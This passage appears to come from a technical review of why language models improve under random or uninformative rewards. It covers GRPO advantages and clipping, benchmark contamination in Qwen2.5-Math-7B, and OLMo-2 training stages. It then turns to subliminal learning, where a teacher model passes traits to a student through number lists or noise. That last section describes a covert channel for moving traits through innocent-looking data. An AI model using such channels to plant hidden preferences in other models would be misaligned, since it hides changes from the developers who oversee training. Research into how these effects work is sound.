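
A_i = (r_i − r̄) / S

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and S is the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, S is zero and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero.

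Mao and colleagues use the example of a group of four with rewards (1, 0, 1, 0). The average is 0.5, so the rewards differ from it by (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of

(1, −1, 1, −1)

The update then makes the first and third responses more likely and the other two less likely. With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so GRPO can favour some responses only by disfavouring others.

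The advantage of a response applies to every token in it. If a response has nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, training weights all ten steps by the same advantage.

To turn advantages into a change of weights, write s_i for the direction in which the weights would have to move to make response i more likely. Leaving aside clipping, which comes later, and details such as the length of the responses, the group's push on the weights is

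g = (1/G) · (A_1·s_1 + A_2·s_2 + … + A_G·s_G)

When rewards are correct, the positive terms belong to right answers, so the update moves the model towards whatever right answers have in common. If a coin flip decides the reward, the sign of each term doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

### Why a push that averages zero still moves the model

For any set of coin flips there is an equally likely set in which every coin lands the other way. Turning (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 1) turns the advantages (1, −1, 1, −1) into (−1, 1, −1, 1), which reverses the push exactly. Pairing off all the outcomes like this shows that, for a given group of responses,

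average of g = 0

But the individual pushes aren't zero, and their spread is easy to work out. Whenever the coins in a group are not all alike, the squares of the advantages average 1. This happens with probability 1 − 2^(1−G), or 0.875 for a group of four and nearly 1 for a group of 16, and it leads to

spread of g = (1 − 2^(1−G)) / G × C

where C is the covariance of the directions s_1 to s_G, a measure of how much, and along which lines, the responses in the group differ from one another.

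Suppose responses 1 and 3 of a group solve the problem in code, while 2 and 4 solve it in words. We count code as +1 and words as −1, and track only this direction. The rewards (1, 0, 1, 0) happen to reward only the two responses in code, so the push is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +1, the strongest possible push towards code. The rewards (0, 1, 0, 1) give −1, and (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0 because they reward one response of each kind. Of the 16 possible outcomes, five push the model towards code, five push it towards words and six do neither. If all four responses had used code, every outcome would have given 0.

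The coin flips determine which way the model moves along a direction, but the model can only move along directions in which its own responses to the question differ. If it never writes code, for example, random rewards can't reinforce writing code. The starting model and the prompts therefore limit which changes random rewards can make.

Random rewards can change a model even though their pushes average zero across many runs, because the pushes don't cancel within a single run. Someone who steps left or right on each coin toss will typically be about ten steps from the start after 100 tosses, even though the average position over many such walks is zero. GRPO also samples each new group of responses from the updated model, so if early rewards happen to favour code, later groups contain more of it. Once nearly all responses use code, random rewards have little variation left to act on, and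 the habit changes only slowly. Shao and colleagues' runs with different reward probabilities fit this explanation, since they wandered for a while before improving, and those that reached high accuracy stayed there.

Random drift in the weights can even raise a weak model's average score across runs, because its score has more room to rise than to fall. A model that solves 13.5% of its problems can lose at most 13.5 percentage points but can gain up to 86.5, so a few lucky runs can raise the average.

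Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, started with a share of code near the middle of the scale. From there, a purely random walk should lower the share about as often as it raises it. Instead the share rose, and the scores improved fairly consistently. Something must have biased the walk, and the rival explanations differ over what it was.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues blame a safety feature of GRPO. In their set-up the model writes 1,024 responses in a round and then makes eight updates from them, in batches of 128. By the later updates the model has already moved away from the version that wrote the responses, so the algorithm limits how much further it will go. Let ρ be a token's present probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The algorithm maximises

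min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where "clip" replaces any value of ρ below 0.8 by 0.8 and any value above 1.2 by 1.2. For a response with a positive advantage, the push stops once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%. For one with a negative advantage, it stops once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

When rewards are coin flips, positive and negative advantages are equally common, so their effects cancel as long as ρ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only the updates that lower the token's probability remain, and below 0.8, only those that raise it. On average, clipping therefore brings a token's probability back to within 20% of its old value.

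Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that started with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so clipping can only push it up. A token that started at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and small random changes carry it past either one. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping adds probability to what the model was already likely to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already likely to write code, which it happened to be good at.

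They tested this by removing the effect of clipping in three ways. With clipping, random rewards raised the average probability of the model's tokens, the share of code and the score. Without it, there was no robust improvement, although switching clipping off in the program made the runs so erratic that some reached high scores by chance. The other two methods changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per round, while ρ was still 1. This also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so those runs may have shown no gain only because the model had less training.

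Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model, data and learning rate. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. They calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction is too small to teach the model anything. Scores often rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they switched it on.

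Their argument from size is weaker than it looks. The large part of the objective averages zero under coin flips, so over many updates it adds up only in proportion to the square root of their number, while a small push that always had the same direction would add up in proportion to their number. A steady push 17 times smaller would match it after about 17², or 290, updates, and a run of 300 rounds contains 2,400. But much of the correction may not be steady, and it may be far smaller than the calculation allows, so we need the experiments to tell whether the clipping account is right.

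Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping, but one saw no reliable gain and the other often saw a gain. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the studies used different prompts, which could matter a great deal because filler text can raise this model's score by 19 points. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping the main explanation, whereas the first version left the exact mechanism to future work. The gains without clipping are evidence that clipping isn't necessary, though it could still make gains more consistent when the model's habits are good.

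Greater confidence can't explain all the improvements from random rewards. Clipping steadily lowered the entropy of the model's responses, meaning the model produced a narrower range of them. But in Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping, entropy rose and scores also improved. For a choice between two options, they show that unclipped coin-flip training makes the model more decided on average only if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and less decided above that.

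### Is it the stronger models that benefit?

Chen and colleagues instead emphasise how often a model is already right. If most of its responses to a question are correct, a coin flip has few wrong ones to reward. They define the damage done by random rewards as the push towards correct responses that a perfect verifier would have given, minus the push that the coins gave. In a group of G responses of which c are correct,

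push from a perfect verifier = c(G − c)/G

average damage = c(G − c)/G

variance of the damage = c(G − c)/(4G)

With 16 responses, 8 of them correct, the average damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66. This agrees with the team's training runs, which were much smoother when they started near 70% than when they started near 50%.

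But the two top lines are the same. On average, the damage fully cancels the perfect verifier's push, however strong the model, because the coins contain no information about correctness. The formulas are also symmetrical, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 suffers the same damage as one with 14. Damage of this kind can explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve. The researchers add that, in a strong model, more of the damage comes from failing to reward right responses than from rewarding wrong ones. That may make the damage less harmful, but it doesn't create a push towards right answers.

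Their experiments are stronger evidence than the formulas. A Llama model with eight billion weights had been distilled from a stronger reasoning model, so it started at 65.6% on MATH-500. It improved about as much under random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, but the smaller Qwen mathematics model did not. When the team replaced the training problems with harder ones from AIME, a competition for strong school students, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving, while the distilled Llama and a model with 32 billion weights made steady early gains. So the effect can occur in Llama models, and a model's strength has to be judged relative to the problems it trains on. Without clipping, the distilled Llama reached 76.6% within 100 steps, but its updates grew out of control around step 150 and its score collapsed.

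### Narrow and broad prompts

The prompts also vary between experiments, and Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied them on purpose in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. Training on the mathematics problems raised the model's scores, as in the original experiment. Training on the conversations barely improved its scores on problems like those in MATH-500 and lowered them on AMC, a harder set of competition problems. The model's entropy stayed low when it trained on the mathematics problems, but jumped at the start of training on the conversations.

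The team's explanation is that prompts determine which behaviours a model samples, and therefore which ones random rewards can reinforce. Many rounds of training on a few mathematics problems keep reinforcing the model's usual way of doing mathematics. Random rewards on thousands of unrelated prompts reinforce many different behaviours a little, and the model gradually loses its learned preferences.

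The researchers ran the same comparison on OLMo 3, another open model, using a version already fine-tuned by its developers to follow instructions. With 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores for arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed at about step 400, just as its entropy rose sharply. With 100 mathematics problems, its entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly limited to mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge went from about 65% to 62% and following instructions from about 79% to 77%.

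This is a problem for the idea that stronger models benefit, because a model that solves 86% of school word problems is hardly weak at mathematics, although the 100 training problems may have been harder than the test. It is also a problem for the idea that narrow training simply strengthens a model's dominant habits, unless OLMo 3 had a bad habit that didn't show in its high score. Clay and colleagues accept that narrow prompts can make a model worse at a subject as well as better, depending on the starting model, so the prompts alone aren't enough to predict the direction of the change. Their narrow set also covers only one subject and is a hundred times smaller, so the comparison doesn't show whether the subject or the repetition made the difference.

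### The same rollouts for two models

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a better model also writes better rollouts, so its larger gain could come either from the rollouts or from the model itself. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues used OLMo-2-7B, an earlier OLMo model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining on 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The other had trained on only five billion more tokens, of selected, more task-focused text.

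Each of the two snapshots generated a set of responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the team stored both sets with random rewards. They then trained each snapshot on each set 16 times, for 500 updates each time. Within a set, both snapshots received the same responses and rewards.

| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
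| Earlier snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later snapshot gained more from either set. The coins rewarded the same number of wrong responses for both learners, so rollout quality can't explain the difference between them. It may explain part of the difference between the sets, since both snapshots learned more from the later snapshot's responses.

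In the best run in the table, the later snapshot reached 80.0% after training on responses from a model that solved 2.5% of the test problems. Those responses can hardly have taught it arithmetic, so the improvement most plausibly came from something it had acquired before the experiment.

When snapshots trained on their own responses, the effect of random rewards appeared late and was unstable. Very early in pretraining, correct rewards added 0.4 points on average and random rewards 0.5. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3. Five billion tokens later, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, and four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. But across the twelve snapshots tested from that last stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots gained more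 than 10 points. A poor result with one snapshot is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Random tokens in place of questions

If the model can move only along directions in which its responses differ, random rewards should not improve its mathematics when the prompt keeps it from attempting mathematics. The random-token experiment described earlier fits this prediction. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its mathematics instruction, but no run got much beyond its starting score when the whole prompt was random. Mao and colleagues report the same contrast for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

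Neither kind of prompt contained a problem that the model could get right, so the number of correct responses can't explain the difference. The instruction made the model write its responses in the form of worked solutions, and the random rewards could then reinforce one way of writing solutions over another. Without the instruction, the responses presumably varied in ways that had little to do with arithmetic, so even a lucky sequence of rewards had nothing useful to reinforce.

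The experiment doesn't show how deep the change goes. An instruction that asks for reasoning and a marked final answer may mostly have helped the model present answers it could already work out. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may be superficial, and that the model may only have learned to produce its correct responses more reliably. They propose checking whether a trained model answers equivalent versions of a question consistently, as one would expect if it understood the method.

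## Whether random rewards bring out memorised answers or skill

Coin-flip rewards teach a model no mathematics, so when its score rises, it is unclear what the training brought out. The model may have memorised the test. It may have been able to solve the problems all along but written its answers in a way that the grading program misread. Or it may have had a general skill that it used only some of the time.

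If a gain comes from recalling memorised answers, it should disappear on problems that appeared after the model's training ended. If it comes from presentation, a different prompt or grading rule should produce it without any training. A gain in skill should remain on new problems with any prompt and grading rule. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

### Completing a problem from its opening words

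*Reasoning or Memorization?* checked directly for memorised problems by showing each model the first part of a problem and comparing its continuation with the real ending. One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, which is about the same size, made up a different question.

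The table gives the share of problems that two models completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The AIME figures make the most convincing comparison because they come from the same competition in successive years. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which dates from 2024, completed six of the 30 problems from that year's competition and none from the 2025 competition, whose problems had not yet been written. The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern.

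The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 problems with all or part of the text. It answered 72.2% correctly when given the full text, 53.6% when given the first 60%, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. Most problems can't be solved from 40% of their text, so recall alone could account for more than half of the model's score on the complete problems.

The paper compares the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but that model scored only 1.6% on the complete problems, so the 2.4% can't show whether it had memorised them. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, is a fairer comparison. It scored 43.6% on the complete problems, 15.0% on the first 60% and 7.4% on the first 40%, a much steeper fall.

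This is strong evidence that the Qwen models had trained on the MATH-500 problems, and probably on worked solutions too. It doesn't show that random rewards raised the score by improving recall, since a model can memorise a test and also be good at mathematics.

### Freshly generated arithmetic

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from random rewards because it was good at mathematics, it should also gain on problems it had never seen. To test this, the same team wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds random arithmetic expressions. It takes whole numbers between 0 and 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins them with 1 to 20 additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions.

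The answers are often long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592. A reward for exact answers would almost always be zero, so the researchers rewarded closeness instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200 and the model writes 200.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.001 for the relative error, so its reward is 0.799.

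The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards raised the score steadily until it passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Under random rewards, training was unstable and brought at most small gains, which they attribute to learning the answer format. These gains mostly disappeared with ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination rather than mathematical strength explains the gains on MATH-500.

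The experiment shows that random rewards don't reliably improve a strong model on every kind of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about MATH-500, because long decimal arithmetic and competition problems need different skills. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have had some skill at competition problems that it wasn't fully using, but none at ten-step decimal arithmetic. Random rewards would then have helped only with the competition problems, even without any contamination.

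The paper's second argument is based on the overlap between the model's responses before and after training, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Under random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on the generated arithmetic. The researchers take the high overlap as a sign that the model was retrieving stored solutions. But a model would also change its wording less on problems it already knew how to solve, so the comparison doesn't separate memory from skill.

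LiveMathBench is more like MATH-500 and shows no sign of contamination, so it should be a better test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a marginal gain on it. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that all three kinds of training brought out the same thing. The paper attributes this to formatting or latent ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only about 7 of the 100 problems before training, and chance alone moves a score that low by two or three points, so the test could easily miss a real gain in skill.

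### Tracing the answers inside the model

The same paper looks for recall inside the model by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, its term for random, format-only and wrong-answer rewards.

Its first measurement is perplexity, which expresses how unsure a model is about a given text. For an answer of T tokens, y_1 to y_T, following a question X,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | X, y_1 … y_{t−1}) )

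A perplexity of 1 means the model is completely certain, and a perplexity of 4 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing each token from four equally likely options. During training, Qwen's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of the problems. Llama3.1-8B's perplexity rose on both. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. These measurements come from training with incorrect rewards, which depend on the answer key, so they don't strictly describe training with random rewards.

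The researchers then looked for where in the network the change takes effect. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and is often thought to store facts. Using a method called path patching, the researchers ran the original model on a question it got wrong, replaced the activations at one layer with those of the trained model, and checked whether this recovered the correct answer. Replacing the feed-forward activations recovered more correct answers than replacing the attention activations. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

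The paper concludes that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer, and that the layers from 21 on have adapted to pass it along. The researchers report that changing how strongly particular feed-forward neurons in this region respond could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated tests. They also report that disabling the circuit removed the gains on those tests without harming general reasoning.

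The intervention is the best evidence in the paper because it shows that specific parts of the network matter for the gain. Whether it also shows that those parts store answers, rather than a way of solving problems, depends on how the researchers chose their examples. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, a definition that fits newly solved questions as well as newly remembered ones.

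The Llama comparison has a similar weakness. Spurious rewards hardly improved Llama, so there was little for the method to recover. The paper nevertheless takes the fact that replacing Llama's activations recovered almost nothing as confirmation that the circuit is specific to contaminated models. A better comparison would be a model whose score had risen on problems it could not have memorised.

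The choice of tests is also odd. The paper studies contamination on MATH-500 and MinervaMath because they showed the largest changes under spurious rewards. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the MinervaMath problems when given the first 60% of each, and even with the first 80% it did about as badly as Llama. It might have memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, but if it didn't, a large change on a test with no visible sign of contamination is evidence that recall is not the whole explanation.

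### The chat template

A much plainer explanation accounts for most of the gain on MATH-500. Developers wrap each question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers and instructions that presents it as part of a conversation. Models that have learned to follow instructions have trained on such templates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that has not, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports how much the template costs it:

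| Model and what it saw | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full problem | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% of the problem | 53.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, full problem | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, full problem | 43.6% | 38.8% |

The template lowered the base model's score by 21.6 points, almost the same amount that random rewards had added in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Random rewards therefore brought the model roughly to where it would have been without the template. Rewarding correct answers took it to 78.5%, about six points higher. The two teams' set-ups were not identical, so differences of a point or two mean little.

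Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a broader version of this criticism. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the model developers' figures or with standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was far too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does under a proper evaluation. They attribute the differences to settings that don't change the weights, such as the prompt format, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and the method of extracting answers.

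Chandak and colleagues relied on published figures rather than rerunning every experiment, and they concede that some comparisons are uneven because Qwen's official scores come from prompts that include worked examples. They argue, however, that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

Much of what random rewards brought out in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was available with a better prompt, as the filler-text result also suggested, but it could still include memorised answers. The template cut the model's success on problems it was shown only in part from 53.6% to 20.2%, a larger fall than on complete problems. A model that recovers from the template's effects regains its memorised answers along with its other abilities, and the MATH-500 score doesn't distinguish between them.

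### Three stages in the training of OLMo-2

The clearest evidence for skill comes from Mao and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-2-7B with their generated arithmetic problems, 200 of which they kept for testing. They took 25 snapshots from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, the shorter stage that follows. They trained each snapshot in four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards, each lasting 500 updates.

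They describe three stages in how the model responds:

- In the dormant stage, neither kind of reward helps much. The model has too little of the skill for further training to build on.
- In the receptive stage, correct rewards produce large gains and random rewards produce little.
- In the autodidactic, or self-taught, stage, random rewards can produce large gains too.

OLMo-2 went through the stages in this order, and it entered the third when its average gain from random rewards jumped from 4.3 to 26.8 points. Two other models partly followed the same course. SmolLM2, a smaller model, never got past the receptive stage. In OLMo-3, large gains from random rewards appeared only late in mid-training.

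The researchers repeated the experiment with two other tasks. In the code task, the model had to write a short Python function, and the prompt included one of the tests the function had to pass. The lookup task was the one about invented people and cities, with eight facts in each prompt. For example, the model might read that person A's teacher is person B and that person B lives in a certain city, and then have to say where person A's teacher lives.

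The timing of the three stages differed between tasks. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised the lookup score from 3.0% to as much as 97.5%, while the best arithmetic run reached only 8.5%. So the stages describe a model's progress on one task, not its general maturity.

New arithmetic problems and invented people rule out the simplest version of the memory explanation, in which the model recites stored answers. The code task can't rule it out, because its problems come from a public benchmark.

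### How well the three stages hold up

The gain of 26.8 points is the largest of any snapshot, and most of the other mid-training snapshots gained far less or got worse. The 96 mid-training runs with random rewards rose on average from 18.5% to 22.2%, a gain of 3.7 points. This is slightly less than the 4.3-point gain at the end of pretraining, which was supposed to be the less responsive stage.

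Large improvements were more common in mid-training. Fifteen of the 96 mid-training runs finished at 50% or more, compared with none of the 200 pretraining runs. Another 20 reached 50% but later fell below it, because random rewards can undo an improvement as easily as they produce one. Losses in other runs nearly cancelled out the gains from the successful ones.

For the other tasks, the paper relies mostly on the best run at each snapshot, which makes the pattern look more regular than it is. The table shows the score before training, the average after random rewards, and the best of the eight runs in brackets.

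| Tokens into mid-training | Arithmetic | Lookup | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 13.5 → 40.3 (77.5) | 55.0 → 18.2 (81.0) | 7.0 → 4.8 (19.0) |
| 13 billion | 19.0 → 7.3 (20.0) | 66.0 → 39.8 (79.5) | 0.0 → 2.4 (14.5) |
| 26 billion | 23.5 → 14.8 (32.5) | 49.5 → 18.4 (35.0) | 0.0 → 0.2 (1.0) |
| 50 billion | 20.5 → 13.8 (23.5) | 46.5 → 39.4 (81.0) | 0.0 → 2.4 (19.0) |

Random rewards lowered the average lookup score at all of these snapshots, and only five of the 32 runs ended higher than they began. The paper defines the autodidactic stage by average gains, and by that definition OLMo-2 never reached it on the lookup task.

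Choosing the best of eight runs adds too little information to explain a score of 77.5%, so some snapshots did have an ability that their ordinary scores understated. But random rewards do not reliably bring it out. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after 1,224 exploratory runs, all on mid-training snapshots, so the pretraining snapshots might have responded better to other settings.

"Self-taught" is also an overstatement, because the mid-training data included synthetic school mathematics and the GSM8K training questions, both very similar to the problems that Mao and colleagues generated. The gains therefore appeared just after the model had trained on this kind of problem. They are still real, since the test problems were new, but random rewards may have brought out what the model had recently learned and not a general capacity to improve.

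### The grading rule

The OLMo results depend on how a program reads the answer almost as much as Qwen's depend on the template. The prompt asked the model to put its final answer on a separate line after a special marker. Mao and colleagues graded leniently, accepting a correct number even without the marker. When they applied the strict rule, all 15 successful runs fell below 50%, and 11 fell to zero.

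This is almost the reverse of the format explanation for Qwen, because in many runs with random rewards OLMo-2 stopped presenting its answers as the prompt asked but got more of them right. In one published example, from a related run trained on unrelated questions, the model calculates the cost of some purchases, subtracts it from the amount paid and states the correct change in an ordinary sentence. That run scored 86.5% under the lenient rule and 0% under the strict one.

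The starting scores are even more sensitive to grading. Some snapshots answer a question correctly and then invent another question, and the lenient grader may pick up a number from the invented one. Mao and colleagues regraded two snapshots, ignoring everything after a new question began. The score at the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the score at the first mid-training snapshot rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%. By that measure, the snapshot from the end of pretraining was much better at arithmetic.

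Random rewards had opposite effects on the two snapshots when both trained on the same stored responses. The mid-training snapshot improved from 14.5% to an average of 38% or 39%, depending on which responses it trained on, still below where the earlier snapshot started. The earlier snapshot got worse, falling to 29% or 21%. In the same runs, the share of the mid-training snapshot's responses with a marked answer fell from 93.5% to about half.

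Early mid-training may have taught the model to give a marked answer too quickly, and random rewards may sometimes have broken that habit, so that the model went back to working through the problem. This would fit the figures, but Mao and colleagues didn't test it, and they caution that nobody has validated the alternative grading rule. If this explanation is right, the skill was already fully present at the end of pretraining, and the new habit interfered with it. Its return would then be reactivation, much like the return of unlearned knowledge, except that nobody had suppressed the skill on purpose.

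### Models with no known contamination

Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model that gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests the effect may not be peculiar to Qwen. The distilled model probably didn't memorise many answers in pretraining, since Llama3.1-8B, a model of the same family and size, completed hardly any of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words.

However, the distilled model was also trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, which may well have included solutions to public problems, and it too was tested on MATH-500. So this result makes a purely Qwen-specific explanation unlikely, but it can't rule out memorised answers. An easy way to check would be to show the distilled model the first part of each problem, as the Fudan researchers did with Qwen.

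Most models gain little or nothing from rewards without information, and any improvement depends on what the model has already learned. *Checking the Checkers* reviews two experiments, one on programming tasks and one on mathematics questions, in which researchers corrupted a working verifier until its verdicts had no overall correlation with correctness. In the mathematics experiment, they did this by reversing the verdicts on half of the questions. The models in both experiments learned nothing. But training can make very effective use of a reward that carries some information. With verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with a reliable verifier.

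### What the training brought out in each model

Random-reward training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by reactivating performance that the chat template had hidden. That performance came from both memorised answers and real mathematical ability. The model's success on truncated problems shows that the memorised part is large, but no experiment has yet measured its share of the gain. The small, inconclusive changes on LiveMathBench suggest that the model's ability on new competition problems improved modestly at best.

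OLMo-2's gains on generated arithmetic problems can't come from stored answers, so they come from a reactivated skill, which probably includes working through problems before answering. The gains are unreliable, and they appeared in a model that had recently been trained on similar problems. The few successful lookup runs also suggest a reactivated skill, though random rewards did more harm than good in that task.

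It is unclear whether the distilled Llama model's gains reflect reasoning habits or solutions that it picked up from the model it was distilled from.

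## When unrelated teacher data carries something new

Training on coin flips or encyclopedia articles can bring out only what is already in a model's weights. A teacher model may contain knowledge that the student lacks, and that knowledge can affect its choice of words even when the text is about something else. Subliminal learning is the best-studied example. Most demonstrations involve preferences, which take very little information to transmit, but a few recent experiments have transmitted abilities that the student could not have had beforehand.

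### Owls in number lists

In their owl experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through a system prompt stating that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They filtered its answers so that only numbers remained, then trained the student on those numbers without the prompt.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model named a cat in 3.1% of its answers, a student trained on number lists from a teacher with no preference in 2.9%, and a student trained on lists from a cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. Fine-tuning on numbers therefore doesn't create the preference by itself, and the difference must come from which numbers the teacher generated.

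A trait usually passes from teacher to student only if the two models share a base. Cloud and colleagues found, for example, that the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The trait may have left traces there in the ordinary meaning of the text, which any model could pick up.

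Transmitting a preference for owls takes little information because the student can already describe and praise owls. The lists only have to indicate which animal to favour, and picking one animal out of 16 takes 4 bits. When Li and colleagues trained students to match the cat-preferring teacher's activations at only two to five randomly chosen positions out of 3,584, the students still named cats in 50% to 63% of their answers.

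The trait that students pick up is often imprecise. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on lists from teachers that loved cats and others on lists from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat lovers named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude came through better for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

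*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a teacher's preference affects the student's liking for 30 related things. A teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. A preference can still be recognizable when it shifts to related answers, but a student that learned only that an event happened "some time in the 1940s" would still get the date wrong.

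### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the student starts out untrained. It uses a small image classifier and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes a version in which the network has 13 outputs. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three have no assigned meaning. The teacher and the student begin as identical copies with random weights.

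The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits, using only its ten digit outputs. Its three spare outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student then trains on 60,000 images of random noise to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It never receives a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs.

Over 100 repetitions, the students classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues got 75.16% when the teacher and student shared their starting weights and 9.52% when they didn't. Training only the student's output layer left its accuracy at chance, while training only the layers beneath it gave 73.11%. The student therefore learned through the layers that the spare outputs share with the digit outputs.

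Reactivation can't explain this result, because a network with random weights contains no knowledge of handwriting. Everything the student learned about digits came from the teacher, through three numbers per noise image. The student could use those numbers only because it started from the same random weights as the teacher.

### The first-order argument

Some calculus shows why the shared start matters. Let w0 be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be w0 + D, where D is a small change. Write f(x; w) for the list of outputs that a model with weights w gives on input x. Because D is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's roughly in proportion to it:

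f(x; w0 + D) ≈ f(x; w0) + J·D

J is a table of sensitivities, which records how much each output changes on input x when each weight changes slightly. The student starts at w0 and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, that difference is J·D. One step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by

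step = η · Jᵀ·(J·D)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with D, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers term by term and adding up:

D · step = η · ‖J·D‖² ≥ 0

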